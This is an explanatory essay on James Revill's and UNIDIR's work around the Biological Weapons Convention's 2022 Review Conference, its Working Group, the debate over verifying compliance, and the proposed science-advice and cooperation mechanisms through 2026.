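# James Revill and UNIDIR on the Ninth Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention and its Working Group

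## The 2022 conference and the work Revill and UNIDIR did for it

James Revill heads the Weapons of Mass Destruction and Space Security programmes at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva. He has specialised in the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. It entered into force in 1975, and by the end of 2022 it bound 185 countries, known as its states parties. About every five years they hold a Review Conference to assess how the Convention is working and decide what to do next. Before the Ninth Review Conference in late 2022, Revill and his colleagues briefed the diplomats attending and wrote studies for them. The conference created a Working Group to find ways to strengthen the Convention, and Revill has since written about what the group could achieve.

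### What the Convention bans and what it lacks

Article I of the Convention bans agents and toxins in kinds and amounts that "have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It doesn't list forbidden microbes, so legality depends on intent. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but growing the same anthrax for a weapon would break the treaty. Revill (2024), in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, credits this definition with keeping the ban current as biology has changed.

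The Convention has no standing organisation and no system of verification, meaning no agreed methods for collecting and assessing data to judge whether states keep their obligations. Revill, Borrie and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review*, contrasted it on both points with the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The Biological Weapons Convention's secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, had three staff before the 2022 conference, and the Convention's whole budget for 2023, including meetings, was $2.1 million. The unit's mandate is temporary, and the unit closes if a Review Conference cannot agree to renew it.

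States parties decide by consensus, so a decision passes only if no state party objects. The rules of Review Conferences allow a vote once all efforts at consensus have failed, but the President must first defer it for 48 hours, and states parties have never held one. Revill and colleagues thought a vote was hardly practical, because a President is unlikely to give up on consensus before the last day, when fewer than 48 hours remain.

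States parties once tried to add verification. In 1991 they set up VEREX, a group of experts on possible measures, and from 1995 they negotiated a legally binding protocol in the Ad Hoc Group. They meant the protocol to combine verification with measures on Article X, the part of the Convention on exchanging equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes, which developing countries in particular wanted strengthened. By 1999 the talks had slowed, and states were far apart on declarations, investigations and export controls. The United States wavered over whether verification could work at all, and in July 2001 its delegation announced that the approach could not achieve the group's aims. The negotiations collapsed, and the dispute continued at the Fifth Review Conference later that year, which states parties had to suspend for almost a year. They hardly discussed verification together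 for the next two decades.

### Revill's post and UNIDIR's role

Revill wrote his doctorate at the University of Bradford on the evolution of the Convention. According to *Dr James Revill*, a University of Sussex staff profile from his time there, he worked as a consultant to UNIDIR while completing his doctorate and then became a research fellow with the Harvard Sussex Program, which studies chemical and biological weapons. By 2021 he led UNIDIR's work on weapons of mass destruction.

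UNIDIR is an autonomous institute within the United Nations that depends on voluntary funding. Its staff do research and bring diplomats and experts together, but they do not negotiate or have a say in what states parties decide. Norway paid for the 2021 study by Revill and colleagues, with help from France. Norway, France, Germany and the Philippines supported the programme's wider work on biological weapons, and a donor called Effective Giving supported Revill's 2024 article. The four governments also take part in the talks, and a Philippine ambassador ran the 2022 conference's consultations on Article X. UNIDIR's reports carry a notice that the views are those of the individual authors and not necessarily those of the United Nations, the institute or its sponsors. The notice matters here because people at UNIDIR did not all describe the 2022 result in the same way.

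### What UNIDIR offered states beforehand

Revill wrote the 2021 study with John Borrie, Emma Saunders and Richard Lennane. Borrie had worked on the protocol negotiations as a diplomat for New Zealand and Lennane as one for Australia, and Lennane later headed the Implementation Support Unit. The four of them interviewed officials and experts who had taken part in earlier Review Conferences or followed them closely, and used the interviews to write a guide for officials new to the subject.

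Much of their advice concerned preparation. They urged states to nominate a President early, choose someone with a personal commitment to the Convention, and give that person time and money. They also recommended circulating proposals well ahead and building coalitions across the regional groups, citing 2006, when the European Union, a group of Latin American countries, and seven countries including Japan and Australia submitted papers similar enough to help the conference progress. They advised states to work out costs early, too. In 2011 a few European governments announced on the last day that they could not support a larger budget, which blocked a plan to expand the Implementation Support Unit from three staff to five.

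The guide also dealt with accusations of cheating, which had come up in some form at every previous conference. Revill and colleagues saw two ways to stop them from wrecking the conference. Delegations could leave an accusation on the record of the opening debate but keep it out of the final text, as they did in 1996 and 2006. Or they could refer it to a consultative meeting under Article V, held after the conference.

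Most of the people Revill and colleagues interviewed would have been content with an agreed final text and a renewed programme of meetings. Revill and colleagues thought such modest aims risky because negotiation had pared down the proposals at every previous conference, so states might need to aim high to be sure of even a modest result. They warned that another disappointment could push states into rival initiatives outside the Convention or let it drift into irrelevance.

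Jez Littlewood, a policy analyst who had worked on the Convention as a scholar, diplomat and international civil servant, then wrote *Potential outcomes of the Ninth BWC Review Conference* (Littlewood, 2021). The paper described four possible results and gave a rough estimate of how likely each was. Revill introduced it in January 2022 as a "forthright assessment" and added that the views were Littlewood's own.

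| Outcome | Main benefit | Main risk | Cost per year | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited: no further work until the next Review Conference | Blocks a worse result and allows tempers to cool | Loss of the Implementation Support Unit; lasting damage | From nothing (unit closes) to $0.9 million (unit survives) | Low |
| Status quo: the existing yearly meetings continue | Familiar, flexible and cheap | Little effective action; states turn to agreements outside the Convention | $1.5 million | High |
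| New approach: working groups explore ways to strengthen the Convention | A change of method with no new obligations | An interim step only; any improvement comes later | $2.5 million | Medium |
| Negotiation: a mandate to negotiate new measures | Could produce new obligations and revive interest | Failure would renew old animosity | $3.8 million | Low |

The Ad Hoc Group was a precedent for the time and money the fourth option could require. Littlewood estimated that the group had used 330 days of negotiating time and about $17.6 million in 2020 dollars, and it ended without an agreement. He judged the existing effort, 12 days of meetings and $1.5 million a year, inadequate for the task and told states to prepare to double or triple their investment. On the third option, he cautioned that requiring consensus on the final report would severely limit the value of the exercise, as would excluding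 everyone except governments.

UNIDIR also published on narrower subjects. A list it compiled for the conference included studies of science review, cooperation under Article X, biosecurity training and gender, and Revill and Lennane (2022) had published one on verification that June. Three weeks before the conference opened, Revill moderated an online session, the programme of which is in UNIDIR's *Briefings in Preparation for the Ninth BWC Review Conference* (2022). The incoming President, Ambassador Leonardo Bencini of Italy, made the opening remarks, and the speakers included Littlewood, Lennane and the head of the Implementation Support Unit. VERTIC's *BWC RevCon side event on BWC misconceptions* (2022) records that a UNIDIR speaker took part in an event on common misconceptions about the Convention during the conference. VERTIC is a non-governmental organisation that works on verification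 and on national laws to implement treaties.

### What the states parties decided

Some of the 2021 advice had failed before the conference opened. The presidency was due to go to the Non-Aligned Movement, the largest regional group. Revill and colleagues had thought this might be a good sign, because a President from that group had helped to build trust in 2006. But the group gave up its turn in January 2022, and in April the Western group offered Bencini as President, on condition that the conference move from August to the end of November. Richard Guthrie, who wrote the daily reports in CBW Events' *The Ninth BWC Review Conference* (2022), complained of a President "parachuted into the role four months before the start".

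The plan for handling accusations fared no better. Russia, which had invaded Ukraine that February, alleged that the United States was involved with biological weapons laboratories there. The United States and Ukraine rejected the charge, and Guthrie found that it had little support among experts. Russia had already called a consultative meeting under Article V, which ended in September without consensus, and had then gone to the UN Security Council, which rejected its draft resolution. Delegates had little reason to send the dispute back to a procedure that had just failed to settle it, and Russia wanted its allegations reflected in the final text.

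The conference ran from 28 November to 16 December 2022. A Review Conference normally agrees on a final declaration, made up of a general political statement and an article-by-article review of the Convention, and a separate set of decisions about future work. On the last morning Bencini asked whether delegations could accept the declaration. By Guthrie's account, many minutes of near silence followed before Russia said it could not. The states parties then adopted the rest. The Russian representative later blamed an unnamed country, and the American delegation replied angrily and walked out.

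The United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) therefore consists of a procedural report and the decisions. The main decision created the Working Group, open to all states parties, to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures" and recommend them. Its mandate covers seven topics:

- international cooperation and assistance under Article X
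- scientific and technological developments
- openness and confidence-building between states
- compliance and verification
- the laws and other measures by which each state carries out the Convention at home
- help under Article VII for a state that a violation has put in danger, and preparation for such a case
- organisational, institutional and financial arrangements

The conference gave the group 15 meeting days a year from 2023 to 2026 and urged it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. The group works by consensus and must adopt its report the same way. The report then goes to the Tenth Review Conference, due no later than 2027, or to an earlier special conference if states parties request one. The states parties added that none of this affects the 1994 mandate of the Ad Hoc Group, which lets those that still want the old protocol keep their claim to it.

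Paragraphs 18 and 19 deal with two new bodies: a cooperation mechanism for Article X, and a science and technology mechanism to review developments and advise states parties. In both cases the conference, in peculiar wording, "decides to develop with a view to establishing" a mechanism, and leaves the Working Group to recommend how. Neither body came into existence. The states parties also renewed the mandate of the Implementation Support Unit until 2027 and gave it one more post.

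A draft of 15 December shows how much went in the last day. In that draft both bodies had names and structures. A Cooperation Advisory Group would have had a voluntary trust fund and an action plan, and a Scientific Advisory Group open to all would have worked with a smaller reporting committee. The Implementation Support Unit would have gained two officers, one for each field. Mackby and Katakam (2023), in *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*, observe that states could then have begun substantive work in these bodies at once. Other proposals disappeared altogether during the negotiations:

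- the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a model code of conduct for scientists that China had initiated and the United States supported
- recommendations on oversight of infectious disease research and on model national laws
- steps to get more states to submit their confidence-building measures, the yearly reports on relevant laboratories and activities, which only about half of them file
- a database for assistance under Article VII
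- SecBio, a platform for biosafety and biosecurity that France, Senegal and Togo had proposed
- the proposed wording on gender, and all mention of COVID-19 outside the procedural report

The result is closest to the new approach among Littlewood's four outcomes. He had given that outcome a medium chance and thought the status quo most likely. But states parties adopted a limited version of the new approach. He had assumed a final declaration and six weeks of work a year, and they agreed on three weeks and no declaration. The 2023 budget was about 40 per cent above the $1.5 million he had called inadequate, well short of double. States parties also required the consensus report he had warned against.

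The match is not evidence that UNIDIR's papers changed anyone's position. Bonnie Jenkins, the American under secretary of state, had called for a working group on compliance in November 2021, before Littlewood's paper came out, and he cites her speech. Canada and the Netherlands later turned the idea into a text for the conference. UNIDIR set out the costs and risks of choices that governments were already considering.

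### How observers judged the result

Revill wrote in March 2024 that, given the rivalry between major powers, it was "remarkable" that 185 countries had agreed on a forward-looking plan that included compliance and verification. (The Convention had 185 states parties, of which 137 took part in the conference.) He was comparing the result with the silence since 2001, and by that measure the word is fair. Littlewood and Lentzos (2024), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, count Russia's accusations among the events that brought states back to the subject, so the dispute that helped to block the declaration may also have helped to reopen the discussion of verification.

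Three of Revill's colleagues, Vivienne Zhang, Manon Blancafort and Sarah Erickson, had been less positive a year earlier in UNIDIR's *What's Next?* (2023). Judging the outcome against the proposals under discussion, they called it a "modest success" and regretted the missing article-by-article review and the weakened plans for the two mechanisms. They saw "latent potential" in the Working Group, but also a risk that "consensus-by-deferral", agreeing only to decide later, would stifle it as it had stifled the meetings before 2022.

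The biosecurity scholar Filippa Lentzos assessed the conference in *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation*, written for the yearbook of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. She considered the new programme of work the most successful result. She saw a risk that the deadlock would persist and leave the Tenth Review Conference with nothing of substance, though the states parties had at least preserved a process for talking. Her judgement is close to that of Zhang, Blancafort and Erickson. It is independent of UNIDIR's position, but she is connected to the institute's circle, having written for UNIDIR in 2019 and published with Littlewood.

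Guthrie questioned the deferral most pointedly. He regarded the Working Group's mandate to discuss compliance as perhaps the most significant step forward. But the states parties had also asked the group to design the two mechanisms they had just failed to agree on, and he wondered whether the same difficulties would return there. The group did not finish by the end of 2025. Its report was still a draft under revision when its penultimate session closed on 21 August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

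## Whether and how compliance can be verified

In 1968, as governments discussed the ban that became the Convention, the British ambassador said that a fully effective system of verification was "beyond the wit of man". Revill (2025) quotes the remark in *The BWC Working Group*, a chapter in an Indian volume for the Convention's fiftieth anniversary, and partly agrees. He doesn't think any system that states could accept and afford would guarantee detection, but he thinks they could build one that gives them more confidence in each other. He has set out how they might do this in four texts since 2022.

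### Combining weak evidence

Revill starts with VEREX, the expert group that met four times in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 possible verification measures. Some would have been carried out from a distance, such as scanning scientific publications, tracking trade in equipment and studying satellite images. Others would have required access to a facility, for example to interview staff. The experts concluded that combining some of the measures would strengthen the Convention, but they also recorded technical shortcomings.

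In *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*, Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022) revisited the list to see what had changed in 30 years. The best commercial satellite images showed details of 5 to 10 metres in the early 1990s and show details of 30 centimetres today. Anyone can now search the world's scientific literature online. Microbial forensics, which tries to trace an outbreak or attack to its source, has advanced considerably since American investigators used it on the anthrax letters of 2001. Metagenomic sequencing reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, so it can detect a pathogen nobody was looking for.

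Hiding a programme has become easier too. Single-use bioreactors, for example, let a plant switch quickly from one product to another. Negotiators in the 1990s designed their protocol mainly to catch large state programmes, but most known programmes produced weapons better suited to small covert operations.

Revill proposes layering the measures so that weak clues add up. For example, trade records might show an institute buying large fermenters, while its scientists publish nothing and satellite images reveal a new building behind a guarded fence. A vaccine maker might have an innocent reason for each, but together they would justify a question, and the reply, or a visit, would add evidence. United Nations inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s found that using many tools together was far more reliable than depending on a few. This supports layering, but Iraq had just lost a war, and the inspectors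 had coercive powers that the Convention's states parties are most unlikely to grant each other.

Revill and colleagues doubted that the compromise protocol text of 2001 would have improved confidence much even then. Rather than simply resume the protocol negotiations, they preferred a package of a new technical review of verification tools, agreed channels for raising and investigating accusations, and stronger institutions, including support for cooperation under Article X. The channels matter because even good forensic methods are of little use if states have no accepted way to request them.

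Ambassador Varma of India draws a different lesson from the same history in *Negotiating the Protocol to the BWC* (2025). He calls the prospects for a legally binding protocol "very dim" but thinks it would be a mistake to give up the goal. In his view, piecemeal efforts produce a patchwork and states still need a comprehensive agreement. He would accept an imperfect one at first, with a menu of verification measures that improves over time. The first steps he proposes are close to Revill's, but he wants them to lead to a legally binding agreement, whereas Revill leaves the final legal form open.

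In *Verifying the BWC*, a primer for the new Working Group, Revill (2023) proposed defining verification as collecting and analysing data, by methods that all states parties have agreed on, to check compliance with explicit treaty obligations. The data would often fall well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, so governments would still have to make a political judgement. He also listed warning signs, adapted from a 2013 British paper, though most mean little on their own. They include secretive laboratories that publish nothing, hidden purchases of equipment and repeated refusals to answer questions under Article V.

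In the primer he also described a "yawning gap" between what is technically feasible and what is politically possible. In the 1990s states broadly agreed that someone should be able to investigate a suspected violation, but then argued bitterly over the rules. In 2024 Revill added that states must also find a system financially acceptable. He is persuasive about the politics, but nobody yet knows how wide the gap is, because states have not assessed the technology together since 1993 and, as Revill says, still need to find out whether routine inspections would help.

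Revill sets a modest standard for success, which is that states should aim for a system in which the security benefits of belonging exceed the overall benefits of staying out. That seems a reasonable test for most countries, but it is less persuasive to a government that already suspects a rival of cheating, because that government will want to know whether the system would catch the rival.

### What verification is for

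When the Working Group first debated verification, in December 2023, delegations did not agree on what verification was for. A year later, several had put their views in writing. France, with Belgium, Hungary, Morocco and the United Kingdom, wrote that its functions were to build confidence in compliance, reduce distrust and deter violations. Switzerland saw the purpose as reaching an informed judgement of compliance with Article I, which contains the ban itself. Germany considered Articles I to IV all particularly relevant, so verification would also cover the destruction of old weapons, transfers to others and national laws.

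These papers give compatible purposes for verification but differ on its scope. Verifying only Article I would mean looking for weapons work. Covering Article IV as well would mean checking whether a country has the laws to stop its own citizens from making weapons, which is easier to establish but reveals less about what the government is doing. According to CBW Events, some delegations in August 2025 also wanted to include Article X, while others wanted to check only the prohibitions. One argument for including Article X is that if others may inspect developing countries' laboratories, those countries should be able to check whether richer states share technology as they promised.

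Revill invited four experts to answer the same basic questions and edited their responses as *The Focus and Function of BWC Verification* (Lele, Littlewood and colleagues, 2024). The experts disagree on substance.

Anastasia Malygina of Saint Petersburg State University wants a legally binding system with the same rules for everyone. It would begin with declarations in the first year, continue with inspections of certain types of facility, and expand after five years. Ajey Lele, of the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, also insists on a collectively agreed process that applies consistently to all, and adds that the process must not hamper peaceful research.

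Littlewood rejects equal treatment as a requirement. He points out that accusations of offensive work concern fewer than 10 per cent of states parties, so intrusive checks on everybody would mostly burden countries that nobody suspects. He would adjust scrutiny to each country and its record. He also thinks verification can be a national or regional undertaking, and that its first task is to establish whether someone has used a biological weapon. Revill's primer, by contrast, treats verification as requiring collective agreement and leaves aside alleged use, which the UN Secretary-General has a separate mechanism to investigate.

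Matthew Shearer of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gives the most radical answer. He argues that nobody can verify compliance itself, because there is too much biology in the world to check and much of a weapons programme may look identical to legitimate research. He thinks states can instead verify whether a country has carried out specific duties, such as passing laws, overseeing laboratories and filing reports, which a protocol would have to spell out. The proposal is practical, but a government could fulfil every one of these duties and still run a secret programme. Shearer accepts this, and offers the record of implementation as a proxy that raises confidence in compliance.

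Littlewood's position would probably make the most efficient use of inspectors but also be the hardest to negotiate, because under the consensus rule a country that expected extra scrutiny could block the whole system.

### Lists of agents and thresholds

Russia argued in a 2023 working paper that the wording of Article I is ambiguous, and suggested starting from the lists of agents and toxins that negotiators drew up in the 1990s. The argument has some force, because laboratory managers need to know whether to file a declaration and inspectors what to look for. The Chemical Weapons Convention also bans weapons by intent, but it uses lists of chemicals and threshold quantities to decide where verification applies. Revill sees "a clear logic" in agent lists for this purpose, and thinks they could help countries write their own laws.

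The objections are that such lists of agents would take a long time to negotiate and would miss new or engineered ones. A state that wanted to cheat could choose an unlisted agent. This is a serious weakness if the list defines what is illegal, but it matters less if the list only determines who must file a declaration, because Article I's ban would still cover unlisted agents.

Another problem with thresholds, which the protocol negotiators recorded in 1999, is that microorganisms multiply, so a laboratory below its limit in the morning could exceed it within hours. A culture that doubles every half hour grows about a thousandfold in five hours. The amount in a laboratory's freezer is therefore a poor guide to what it could produce by the next day. For the same reason, Revill rules out copying the material accounting of the nuclear and chemical treaties, in which inspectors compare the amounts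 a facility declares with the amounts they find. The objection applies less to toxins, which don't reproduce. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lists two, ricin and saxitoxin.

### Inspections and visits

Russia and China favour routine on-site inspections of industry, and other treaties show that large-scale inspections are possible. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out 2,975 verification missions in 2022. Before the pandemic, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspected 241 facilities a year. Regular access also helps inspectors learn what normal activity looks like, so they might notice a change. China helped fund Revill's primer, though he did not endorse routine inspections in it.

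The United States has doubted the value of inspections, partly because there are so many places to inspect. In 2022 some 17,000 institutions published papers on biology. The protocol negotiators envisaged about 100 visits and inspections a year, and at that rate inspectors would need 170 years to see each institution once. A system limited to high-containment laboratories would be more manageable. The primer cites a count of 51 laboratories operating at the highest level of biological containment and at least 57 operating at the level just below it with extra precautions. Inspectors making 100 visits a year could see nearly all of them annually. But a weapons programme need not use such a laboratory, and even if inspectors visit the right site, they may not be able to tell defensive work from offensive.

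Some states prefer the word "visits", which came into use late in the protocol negotiations to describe a less adversarial approach. In 2024, Switzerland supported regular visits as a source of supplementary information and said that states would need to work out which facilities to visit and how often. In a November 2024 paper on a possible implementation organisation for the Convention, the United States proposed an annual programme of "familiarization visits", with briefings and tours, so that a technical secretariat could learn about facilities and how governments oversee them.

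Revill calls this a slight shift in American policy. It may be smaller than it looks, because the 2024 proposal is close to an earlier American position. Varma recalls that in the protocol negotiations the United States would agree to visits for transparency but not for verification, which the European Union found hard to accept. Revill and Bertherat drew the same distinction in *Transparency and the BWC*, a December 2023 briefing for the Working Group. They wrote that transparency measures can dispel suspicion and encourage compliance but are no substitute for verification. They also warned that incomplete or inconsistent information can make suspicion worse.

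In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention by developing an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not explain what data it would use or who would run it. AI could plausibly help, since software can sift far more publications, patents and trade records than inspectors can. In 2022 Revill and colleagues had already listed machine learning among the promising new tools and pointed to research on using it to trace who engineered an organism.

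They had also said that states would have to validate any such system in advance, and that its supporters would have to answer fears that someone might manipulate the data for political ends. Russia and China would immediately raise those fears about an American system, however accurate it was. Better analysis would not remove the need for access either, because a government can keep incriminating records out of the data.

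### What it might cost

Revill's primer compares the Convention's budget with spending on verification under other treaties. The last column divides each figure by the Convention's budget for 2023.

| Item | Million dollars a year | Multiple of the Convention's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention: meetings and secretariat | 2.14 | 1 |
| Organisation envisaged in the protocol negotiations | 30 | 14 |
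| The same, adjusted for inflation | 53 | 25 |
| Chemical weapons verification and inspections (OPCW) | 32.4 | 15 |
| Nuclear verification (IAEA) | 164.3 | 77 |

In his 2025 chapter, Revill wrote, based on the same comparison, that an effective system would probably need a budget "several orders of magnitude" greater than that of the present Implementation Support Unit. His own figures suggest a budget between one and two orders of magnitude greater, or 10 to 100 times the Unit's. Three orders of magnitude, a factor of 1,000, would mean more than $2 billion a year, about five times the IAEA's whole regular budget.

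The $2.14 million includes the cost of meetings, so the multiples are higher for the unit alone. Littlewood estimates that the unit would cost $0.9 million a year. Chemical verification costs 36 times as much and nuclear verification about 180 times as much, both still far below a thousand times.

The exaggeration matters because cost is one of the main arguments against verification. The organisation envisaged in the 1990s would have employed about 250 people and would cost $53 million a year, less than the OPCW's total budget of $81.2 million. Even $53 million is a lot to ask of governments that could not agree in 2011 to pay for two more staff. The envisaged budget, which also covers the organisation's other work, comes to about half a million of today's dollars per visit or inspection. At that rate, 1,000 visits a year would cost some 250 times the Convention's present budget. Nobody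 can give a firm price until states decide what they want to visit.

### What Revill would do next

The Working Group had only seven days to discuss compliance and verification up to the end of 2025. Revill thought this was far too little time to design a system, and in 2024 he suggested three kinds of work that could proceed alongside the meetings.

One was a new VEREX, a version of which Revill and colleagues had sketched in 2022. It would be open to all states parties and draw on scientists, industry and international organisations. The original group asked how to tell whether a state was making weapons. The new one could also consider a single facility or a small group of people, ask whether an outbreak was deliberate, and suggest what level of suspicion should trigger an investigation. Its findings would show which tools work for which task and where they fail, but governments might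 still not accept the tools. States failed to agree on a protocol even though the first VEREX was encouraging.

He also proposed trial inspections by a group of willing states from different regions. Such trials helped negotiators design the verification system for chemical weapons, and in 1996 Britain and Brazil held a joint practice visit during the negotiations on a biological weapons protocol. New trials could measure how much visitors learn, how far they disrupt a laboratory's work and what a visit costs. The United States and Russia have been arguing without these facts. But volunteers have little to hide, so a more demanding exercise would have the host conceal something harmless to see whether the visitors find it.

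The last was early work with industry. American drug and biotechnology companies feared in 2001 that inspectors would expose their trade secrets, and their opposition influenced the American decision. The chemical industry had been easier to win over, which Nikita Smidovich, a former UN inspector in Iraq, attributed partly to "historical guilt" about its part in chemical weapons. Biotechnology companies don't share that guilt, so Revill's primer suggests incentives, such as visits that also deal with scientific cooperation. Talks with companies could establish what access they would accept and how inspectors should protect confidential data. If that access turned out to be too limited to be worth paying for, it would be better for states to learn this before they negotiate.

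Progress on verifying compliance has been slow. A plan to give the proposed science body a verification task first failed in December 2024, when the Working Group could not agree on the Chair's roadmap.

### The verification text in August 2026

In the draft final report, the states parties leave the substance to another open-ended working group. Many of them had supported such a group in August 2025, with up to 20 days of meetings a year. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), they struggled to agree on what it should discuss. On the first day, 17 August, the United States raised questions about the term "legally-binding", and India wanted any verification arrangement to be equal and non-discriminatory for all states parties. Three days later, the Dutch diplomat running the small-group talks was still trying to settle the new group's agenda and whether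 any arrangements could be legally binding.

On 21 August the Dutch delegation presented a compromise that borrowed the structure of Article I. According to the United Nations transcript of the meeting, it replaced two disputed items with three, covering the activities that Article I prohibits; agents and toxins, including their quantities; and equipment and means of delivery. The Dutch diplomat said the text was deliberately general to avoid prescribing too much of what experts should discuss. The Chair asked whether everyone could accept it, and no delegation objected.

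The compromise allows Russia to raise lists and thresholds again without committing anyone else to them. By the end of the session, delegations had agreed on almost all the items on the new group's agenda. But no state has to keep to the agreement unless the Working Group adopts the whole report at its final session, due from 7 to 11 December 2026.

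## A science advice body and a cooperation body

The 2022 conference left two mechanisms to the Working Group, one for scientific advice and one for cooperation. Although they would do different work, diplomats negotiate them as a pair because the states that most want one are often not those that most want the other.

### Why the two go together

In 2021 UNIDIR surveyed the states parties, then 183, about a body to review science. Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli (2021) reported in *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention* that 39 of the 42 states that replied thought such a body important or essential. The other three were less convinced, citing the Convention's lack of verification and the lack of an institution for Article X.

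Western states were the most likely to call a science body essential. When UNIDIR asked what such a body should cover, 16 of 17 respondents from the Non-Aligned Movement rated international cooperation as important or essential, compared with 7 of 16 Western respondents. Under the consensus rule, either side can block what the other wants. *Options for International Cooperation under Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention* (Revill and Garzón Maceda, 2022) therefore called progress on Article X a prerequisite for success at the Ninth Review Conference. In August 2026 delegations were still reordering paragraphs so that the decisions on the two mechanisms would mirror each other, which CBW Events took as a sign of how closely delegations link the two politically.

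Support for science review comes from both sides of this division, however. Argentina proposed a periodic evaluation of science in 1980, the Soviet Union and two allies proposed a group of scientific experts in 1986, and both Russia and Iran submitted papers on science review in 2016. Iran's paper stressed sharing know-how. Few governments object to a science body as such. They bargain mostly over its form and what they get alongside it.

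### Options for science advice

Article XII of the Convention requires Review Conferences to take new scientific developments into account, and states parties have also held regular expert meetings on them. Revill and colleagues cited complaints from the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, that states had fixed the meetings' topics five years ahead, non-specialists did too much of the talking, and specific questions went unanswered. Meanwhile, the number of countries where researchers published papers on biotechnology rose from 31 in 1990 to 113 by 2018.

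To see what might work better, the three researchers ran the survey, examined 20 scientific review bodies in other fields, interviewed 19 experts and reviewed past proposals. They found the sharpest disagreement over who should take part. Twenty-three respondents preferred limited membership and 12 preferred some form of open membership. A small panel can get through detailed work, but most states parties would have nobody on it and might not trust its advice. An open body has a better claim to speak for all states parties but may turn into another diplomatic meeting. Revill and colleagues suggested that states consider a hybrid.

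They also asked what the body should produce. Of the 42 respondents, 36 wanted analysis and 32 wanted recommendations. The study raised doubts about recommendations, because scientists may not know the politics of the Convention and it was unclear what states would do with the advice. One respondent insisted on balanced geographical representation in any body that recommends action. That constrains the small panel, because the more its advice matters, the more governments will want one of their own scientists on it.

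The survey shows the range of opinion more reliably than how widely each view was held. Participation was voluntary, and the Western Group submitted 17 responses, almost as many as the 18 from the much larger Non-Aligned Movement. Revill and colleagues warned that the results were not statistically representative.

### The design in the draft report

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) adopts a hybrid structure for the science advice body and a similar one for the cooperation body. The Chair issued the draft in October 2025 and has revised it several times since.

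| | Science and technology mechanism | Cooperation mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Body open to all | Review Group: one expert from each state party, four days a year | Advisory Group: the yearly Meeting of States Parties, sitting for up to a day |
| Smaller body | Reporting Committee: up to 25 experts, six days a year | Steering Group: 20 states parties, four days a year |
| Who the smaller body's members speak for | Themselves, as independent experts | Their governments |
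| Main product | Findings and recommendations | A package of projects to fund |
| Money | Mostly compulsory contributions from states parties | Voluntary fund for projects; compulsory contributions for the Steering Group's meeting |

For science advice, a Review Conference would choose broad themes by consensus, and the yearly Meeting of States Parties could assign specific topics within them. The Review Group would write a general review of each topic. The Reporting Committee would then study the topics in more depth and report to states parties. If a question needed outside specialists, the committee could recommend a temporary working group of up to 15 people. None of these advisory bodies could make policy.

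The October draft gives the Implementation Support Unit three new posts to support both mechanisms and other new duties, but its decision on the science mechanism assigns three posts to science alone. If these are the same posts, the unit would have no new staff to run the cooperation fund. CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025) reports estimates that the mechanisms and the proposed working group on verification would cost two to three times the Convention's current budget. In 2021, Littlewood had told states to prepare for roughly that cost.

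Each Review Conference would also have to renew both mandates, so the bargain would last beyond the founding decision. If donors left the cooperation fund empty, a disappointed state party could refuse to renew the science body five years later.

### Choosing the experts

The Chair modelled parts of the science mechanism on the Scientific Advisory Board of the Chemical Weapons Convention. That board also has 25 members, who serve in a personal capacity for rotating terms, with an informal balance of regions and sexes. The Director-General of the OPCW appoints them. The Biological Weapons Convention has no such official, so under the draft, the Review Conference would choose the members, and any state party could object.

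A partial solution gained support in February 2026, according to CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026). The chair of the mechanism would consult states parties and compile a list of scientists from governments' nominations, and the Review Conference would adopt the list as a package. States could then no longer strike out each other's scientists one at a time, though a government that disliked one name could still block the whole list. The first list also poses a problem, because a chair would have to compile it before the Review Conference had created the mechanism. A special arrangement for the first round would solve this.

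The United States wanted to delete all references to equitable geographical and gender representation. On 18 August 2026 it was the only delegation not to join a consensus on that wording. Three days later, delegations agreed on other paragraphs about the committee's composition, including how to replace a member who leaves early. Some had wanted the member's government to name the replacement, but others thought this would make the experts look like national representatives.

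The rules on conflicts of interest remain unsettled. Under the October draft, experts must tell the chair about anything that could affect their impartiality, and the chair can ask them to stay out of the matter. In August delegations asked what would happen to an expert who failed to declare a conflict, and whether the nominating government would share the blame. Guthrie, who has sat on advisory committees himself, argues in CBW Events that experts take declarations seriously because they could lose future roles and funding over a false one. His argument is fair for academics but less reassuring for experts from military laboratories, whom the draft also allows on the committee, because their careers may depend mainly on the governments whose influence the rule is meant to limit.

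### Consensus and timing

The draft requires the experts to adopt their reports by consensus and to include minority views. These requirements are compatible only if dissenters accept having their views recorded instead of blocking the report, which any one of the 25 experts could do. In August 2025, delegations discussed what consensus should mean in this context but reached no firm conclusion. A year later, the Chair removed the subject from the plenary debate so that other work could continue.

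Some delegations wanted the mechanism to report every year, while others wanted only the five-yearly Review Conference to consider its reports. On 19 August 2026 they agreed that the Review Group would report to states parties every year and that the Review Conference would receive a compilation covering all five years. This looks like a good result for those who wanted timely advice, though timely reports can still be of little use. In February delegations had also disagreed about whether reports should contain conclusions or only summarise the discussion, and Guthrie noticed that they had different ideas of how governments would use the reports.

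### Verification as a first subject

Under the Chair's failed roadmap of December 2024, the science body would have worked first on tools for verification. Revill has argued for that order. Scientists could update the VEREX assessment while diplomats continued to debate whether verification should be legally binding. There is also demand for such work, as 38 of 41 respondents to the 2021 survey rated the implications of science for compliance as an important or essential subject.

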